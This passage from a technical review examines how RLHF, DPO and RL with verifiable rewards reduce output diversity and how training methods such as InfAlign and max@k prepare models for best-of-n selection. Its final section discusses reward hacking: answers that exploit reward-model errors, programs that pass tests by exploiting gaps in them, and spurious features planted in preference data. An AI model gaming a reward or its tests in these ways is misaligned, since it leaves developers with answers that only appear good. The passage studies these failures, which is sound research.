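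### Variety before and after RLHF

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, compared supervised and RLHF-tuned versions of LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta. They used the Reddit summarization task from Stiennon and colleagues, PPO and a KL coefficient of 0.05. For each of 500 posts, they drew 16 summaries at a temperature of 1 and measured variety in three ways:

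- The number of distinct word sequences, adjusted for length.
- The average distance between sentence embeddings, which are numerical representations of meaning.
- How often one summary contradicted another instead of implying it.

RLHF made the model's summaries of a given post substantially more alike in wording and meaning (the first two measures) but did not meaningfully change how consistent their claims were with one another (the third). The researchers found no meaningful difference in variety for instruction-following models, but they suspect that their measures work poorly on longer answers.

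They also tried to preserve variety by raising the KL coefficient β. This lowered performance, as they expected, but it also lowered variety. That is hard to reconcile with the exact tilt, since a large enough β must bring back the reference policy and all its variety. Either training had not reached the optimum or the coefficients were too small for that effect to appear. A developer therefore cannot assume that a stronger penalty will make the samples for best-of-n more varied.

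Kirk and colleagues applied best-of-16 sampling to the supervised model but did not report best-of-n results for the RLHF model. GPT-4 rated the selected summaries above single summaries from the RLHF model, but for instruction following it rated the RLHF model's single answers higher. They suggest that supervised models may be preferable for rejection sampling because their answers are more varied, but their experiments do not test whether selection improves answers less after RLHF.

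### How much of the loss comes from RL

The supervised model that serves as the reference policy may already have lost much of its variety. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, traced this loss through Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Its developers released checkpoints after each training stage, which allowed a comparison of three lineages with 7 billion parameters:

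- The Think models learned to reason at length from about 2.3 million examples written by two teacher models, and then went through direct preference optimization (DPO) and RL.
- The Instruct models started from the supervised Think model and trained on examples from more varied sources, followed by the same two later stages.
- The RL-Zero models went straight from the pretrained base model to RL.

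DPO trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model, but its optimum is the same exponential tilt as in RLHF, so it is the stage closest to RLHF with a learned reward. The RL stage used mostly checkable rewards and no KL penalty.

The researchers drew 16 answers per prompt at a temperature of 0.6 on 15 tasks, and removed the reasoning before comparing final answers. The table shows changes in embedding distance, in percentage points of the base model's level:

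| Lineage | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | RL | Variety remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | one stage | 93% |

Most of the loss of variety in both supervised lineages came before preference tuning or RL. If the supervised model is $\pi_0$, this loss limits best-of-n from $\pi_0$ as well as from $\pi_1$, so it cannot explain why selection gains less after RLHF. The DPO column is more relevant to that question. DPO removed 37% of the supervised model's remaining variety in the Instruct lineage and about 11% in the Think lineage, perhaps because the Think model had little left.

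Karouzos and colleagues attribute the steep first drop in the Think models' variety to narrow training data, since two similar teachers cover only part of the range of possible answers. The Instruct data supports this explanation, because further training on broader sources recovered a median of 40% of the lost variety. But the lineages differ in more than the number of teachers, and the Instruct models had already been through the Think stage, so the comparison does not separate the effect of narrow data from the effects of these other differences.

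The loss of variety also differs widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. In the Instruct lineage, the RL stage alone removed 37% of the base model's variety on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The Vendi score estimates the effective number of different items in a set from their similarities. For the tuned models' 16 answers to a GSM8K problem, it was only about 1.3.

How much this near-absence of variety hurts best-of-n depends on which differences disappeared. The Think model answered 93% of the GSM8K problems correctly with one sample, and at least one of its 16 answers was correct on 94–97% of them, so selection could improve accuracy only slightly. Two solutions can also have similar embeddings even though one is correct and the other is wrong because of a single number. Embedding distance is therefore only a rough guide to the spread of true reward, and it does not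 measure the spread of a reward model's scores.

To separate helpful from harmful narrowing, the researchers repeated the measurement on correct answers only. On IFEval, a test of following exact instructions, 83% of the loss of variety remained. The figure was 57–64% on the math tasks and, on two programming tests, 38% for MBPP and less than 10% for HumanEval. The rest of the loss came from removing wrong answers, which does not hurt a developer who wants only the best answer.

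HumanEval gives the clearest example of a model that does better with one attempt but worse under selection. The Think model solved 87.7% of the problems with one attempt, and the Instruct model solved 81.2%. With 16 attempts and a perfect selector, Instruct would reach 98.2% and Think 95.7%. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so this last gap amounts to about four of them. Still, a developer who chose by single-attempt accuracy would pick Think, even though Instruct would solve more problems with 16 attempts and a perfect selector.

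### When a checker supplies the reward

Much of the recent evidence on lost variety comes from RL with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks a math answer or runs tests on code. This setting differs from RLHF in two ways. Some runs have no KL penalty, so their optimum is not an exponential tilt. Also, when the checker is accurate, selecting with it never picks a wrong answer over a right one, so increasing n cannot lower the success rate. If tuning lowers the success rate at large n, that suggests the samples are missing right answers, whereas after RLHF the drop may come from the reward model's errors.

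The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers is correct. If correct answers receive a reward of 1 and others 0, an exact tilt with a KL penalty multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor. This raises their total probability, keeps their relative frequencies and changes nothing on a prompt where every answer is wrong, so pass@k can never fall. Any decline in pass@k therefore means that training has departed from the tilt.

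Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, observed such a departure even with a KL term in the objective. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Base with RL on math problems, and compared how many problems each model solved at least once during training with how many the original model solved using the same number of samples. The models being trained solved problems faster at first but eventually solved fewer in total.

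Their explanation is that losing variety on some problems also reduces it on others. When all sampled answers to a problem are wrong, they receive equal rewards, so that problem contributes no reward signal. Yet during RL the models also produced fewer distinct answers to problems they had not solved, so training on the solved problems must have caused this. In a stacked system, tuning on easy prompts could therefore reduce the benefit of selection on hard ones, where it would help most.

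Song and colleagues counter this with a bonus for rare final answers. Counting distinct texts would be hopeless, but a math problem had fewer than 50 distinct final answers on average even in a large sample. If the model has given answer $a$ to problem $x$ a total of $N(x,a)$ times, the bonus is

$$b(x,a)=\min\left\{1,\sqrt{1/N(x,a)}\right\}.$$

By itself, this bonus helped the models solve more training problems but did not consistently improve test results. Subtracting a constant from the bonus, so that common answers were penalized, worked better. With a constant of 0.5, an answer earns a positive bonus until the model has given it four times. A second method penalizes repeated answers within the current batch, which targets variety at deployment more directly. Both methods beat ordinary training on nearly every test measure, from one sample to 32.

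Researchers still disagree about what a decline in pass@k means. Saha, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *BODHI*, describe one view, that the decline reflects overtraining and not a loss of different ways to reason. To test this more directly, they compared models before and after RL on the same partial solutions to competition math problems. After RL, the models favored some mathematical approaches over others more strongly, not just some wordings, and their sampled continuations followed fewer distinct paths. The same training made models better at obeying the rules of a maze and at backtracking. Some variety is therefore lost in making reasoning more reliable, and restoring all of it would not necessarily improve the best answer.

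### InfAlign: tuning for the selected answer

Because users of a stacked system see only the winner, a policy that usually gives mediocre answers but sometimes an excellent one can be better for best-of-n than one that is reliably good. *InfAlign* builds this into the training objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\;W^{(n)}(\pi\succ\pi_0)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

$W^{(n)}$ is the inference-time win rate, the probability that the best of n answers from $\pi$ scores higher than the best of n from $\pi_0$. Let $u$ be an answer's rank among the reference policy's answers, and let $F(u)$ be the probability that an answer from $\pi$ ranks below $u$. For continuous scores,

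$$W^{(n)}=1-n\int_0^1 F(u)^n\,u^{n-1}\,du.$$

The integral, including the factor n, is the probability that the reference policy wins. It averages $F(u)^n$, the probability that all n answers from $\pi$ rank below $u$, over the rank $u$ of the reference policy's best answer.

The best policy is an exponential tilt of $\pi_0$, but the reward in the exponent is the rate at which $W^{(n)}$ changes when an answer becomes more likely:

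$$R(u)=-n^2\int_u^1 F(v)^{n-1}\,v^{n-1}\,dv.$$

The slope of this transformed reward is $n^2\big(F(u)\,u\big)^{n-1}$, which is tiny at low ranks and large near the top. For n = 4 and a policy that has not yet moved from $\pi_0$, improving an answer from rank 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.05 to $R$, while improving one from 0.9 to 1.0 adds 1.19. Improving a mediocre answer adds little reward because selection would rarely return it. The log-rank reward that corresponds to best-of-n itself is instead steepest among the worst answers.

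Since $F$ depends on the policy and the policy depends on $R$, the equations have to be solved together. With continuous scores, the solution in terms of ranks is the same for every language model and reward model, so the team could find it numerically in a one-dimensional model. In their results, $e^{10u}$ was almost as good as the numerical solution for n = 4, and so was $e^{5u}$ for n = 2.

For each training prompt, the practical algorithm draws 100 answers from the reference policy and replaces the raw score of any new answer with the share of those 100 that score lower, counting ties as half. It then applies the exponential transformation and runs PPO with the result as the reward. The first step, called calibration, puts all prompts on the same scale from 0 to 1, but 100 answers are too few to separate the top 1% from the top 0.1%.

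The experiments used Google's PaLM-2 S with nine KL coefficients from 0.01 to 0.09. At n = 4, the method improved the inference-time win rate over the best competing method by up to 3% for helpfulness in dialogue and up to 8% for Reddit summaries. For harmlessness, the team considered an attacker who picks the worst of four answers, which calls for a transformation that is steep at the low end. The improvement was up to 5%. At n = 32, the gains for helpfulness and summaries were larger.

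These comparisons hold the tuned policy's divergence fixed and leave out the divergence that selection adds. The team defends this choice by arguing that a model should stay useful for purposes that don't involve selection. But the choice favors policies that move far from $\pi_0$ only once selection is applied. In the calculated example below, one policy is a tilt in the rank $u$, which is the best choice for single answers. Another draws half its answers from the reference policy's top 10% and half from the remaining 90%, a crude version of what the transformed reward encourages. The last column shows a stronger rank tilt.

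| | Rank tilt | Half from top 10% | Stronger rank tilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL of tuned policy from $\pi_0$ (nats) | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| Win rate of single answers | 78% | 70% | 82% |
| Win rate when both policies use best-of-4 | 80% | 84% | 84% |
| KL of stacked policy from $\pi_0$ (nats) | 1.84 | 2.11 | 2.11 |

At equal training divergence, the second policy gains four points under best-of-4. At equal total divergence, its advantage disappears, and the stronger rank tilt also gives much better single answers. A developer with a limit on total divergence would therefore need to compare policies at equal total divergence. The reported gains may not disappear in that comparison, because this crude policy is not the optimum that *InfAlign* derives.

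### Max@k: learning from the best of several attempts

Training can also prepare a model for selection without optimizing a win rate. *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2024) develops imitation learning and RL methods for a model whose answers a verifier will select from. It reports that the trained models learned to mix their best answers with more varied ones that might suit a particular prompt better. *InfAlign* objects that the method mainly suits right-or-wrong tasks and has no KL penalty, so the optimal model may lose other abilities. That may be acceptable for a math system with a reliable checker.

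Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *The Best of N Worlds*, extended this approach to graded rewards, using programming problems where the reward is the share of tests that a program passes. They started from the finding that, after ordinary RL, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model solved more problems from the CodeContests dataset with one attempt (25.7%, up from 21.1%) but fewer with 128 attempts (51.6%, down from 54.1%).

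Their objective is max@k, the expected highest reward among k answers:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y_1,\ldots,y_k\sim\pi}\big[\max\{r(x,y_1),\ldots,r(x,y_k)\}\big].$$

A direct estimate of its gradient would draw k answers and credit all of them with the highest reward in the group. A less noisy estimate draws $N\ge k$ answers and averages over every possible group of k. If the answers are in ascending order of reward, this amounts to replacing each reward $r_i$ with

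$$\tilde r_i=\frac{1}{\binom{N}{k}}\left[\binom{i-1}{k-1}r_i+\sum_{j>i,\;j\ge k}\binom{j-2}{k-2}r_j\right].$$

The first coefficient counts the groups in which answer $i$ is the best, and is zero when $i<k$. The others count the groups that contain answer $i$ but whose best answer is $j$. The estimate is unbiased for answers from the current policy. Bagirov and colleagues credit it to earlier work by Walder and Karkhanis. RL algorithms often save computation by reusing answers from a slightly older version of the policy, and Bagirov and colleagues add an approximate correction for these.

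For example, if four answers have rewards of 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 1, ordinary RL compares each reward with the average of 0.425 and makes the two better answers more likely. With k = 2, the transformed rewards are 0.28, 0.28, 0.33 and 0.50, and only the best answer is above the average of 0.35. Training therefore no longer pushes the model toward the decent third answer, which would rarely win.

The next table shows the share of tests passed by a single answer and by the best of 128 on two sets of programming problems, CodeContests and LiveCodeBench. Ordinary RL and max@k training both reuse each batch of answers for three updates.

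| Training | CodeContests, single | CodeContests, best of 128 | LiveCodeBench, single | LiveCodeBench, best of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.317 | 0.710 | 0.266 | 0.598 |
| Ordinary RL, one pass | 0.401 | 0.701 | 0.343 | 0.608 |
| Ordinary RL, four passes | 0.404 | 0.703 | 0.347 | 0.627 |
| Max@k, one pass | 0.370 | 0.718 | 0.338 | 0.616 |

After one pass through the training data, max@k training did slightly better than ordinary RL at 128 samples, by 0.8 to 1.7 percentage points, and slightly worse at one sample, which is the trade it is designed to make. On LiveCodeBench, four passes of ordinary RL did better than one pass of max@k training at both sample counts, though with four times as much training.

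The largest gain was on MBPP, where the best of 128 programs passed 71.0% of the tests, compared with 61.9% before training and 67.3% for the strongest other selection-aware method. The lead over the next-best method tested was statistically significant on four of the five test sets. Training drew only eight answers per problem, so k was at most 8. The gains at 128 samples suggest that training for a small k can preserve variety that helps at a much larger n.

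### Better answers or higher scores

None of these methods corrects a wrong reward. The programming experiments barely address overoptimization, because they use tests to define success in training, selection and evaluation. A program that passes the tests by accident, or by exploiting a gap in them, counts as a success at every stage.

*InfAlign* provides the best available check for a learned reward. A larger model, PaLM-2 M, judged the answers, so the reported gains are not just higher scores from the training reward model. The judge agreed with human preferences on 76–78% of test pairs, close to the rate at which people agree with each other on these tasks. But it was trained on preference data for the same tasks, so it may share some of the reward model's errors. The gains at n = 32 are mildly reassuring, because a policy that mainly exploited reward model errors that the judge doesn't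 share should have scored worse with the judge.

The team also tested whether calibration makes a reward model harder to exploit. They added the word "Sure" to the start of preferred answers in the helpfulness training data, and a stock refusal to preferred answers in the harmlessness data. The calibrated models were more accurate on test pairs where the phrase appeared in the worse answer. Exact calibration never reverses the order of two answers to the same prompt, so it cannot correct a wrong preference. The improvement must come from how the team trained or estimated the calibrated scores. The test did not involve a tuned policy or selection.

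Theory suggests that calibration can help, but that emphasizing the top ranks removes part of the benefit. In the earlier three-answer example, 2% of answers were good, with a proxy score of 1, and 0.05% were exploits, with a proxy score of 1.2. The next table compares the results of tuning on three versions of the reward. In each case, β is set so that tuning multiplies the odds of a good answer over an ordinary one by 55, as before. The same reward model then selects the answer.

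| Reward used in tuning | Exploits among tuned answers | Good answer with best-of-16 | Good answer with best-of-64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 2.8% | 63% | 16% |
| Calibrated rank $u$ | 1.4% | 80% | 40% |
| Transformed rank $e^{10u}$ | 2.0% | 72% | 28% |

Exploits outscore good answers by a fifth of a point on the raw scale but by only about one percentile in rank, so calibration greatly reduces their advantage. The exponential transformation then restores part of it by magnifying small differences near the top. In all three cases, best-of-64 returns fewer good answers than best-of-16. Training for selection reduces the harm here compared with using the raw score, but a developer would still need to choose n using an independent measure of quality, or limit selection in one of the ways described earlier.
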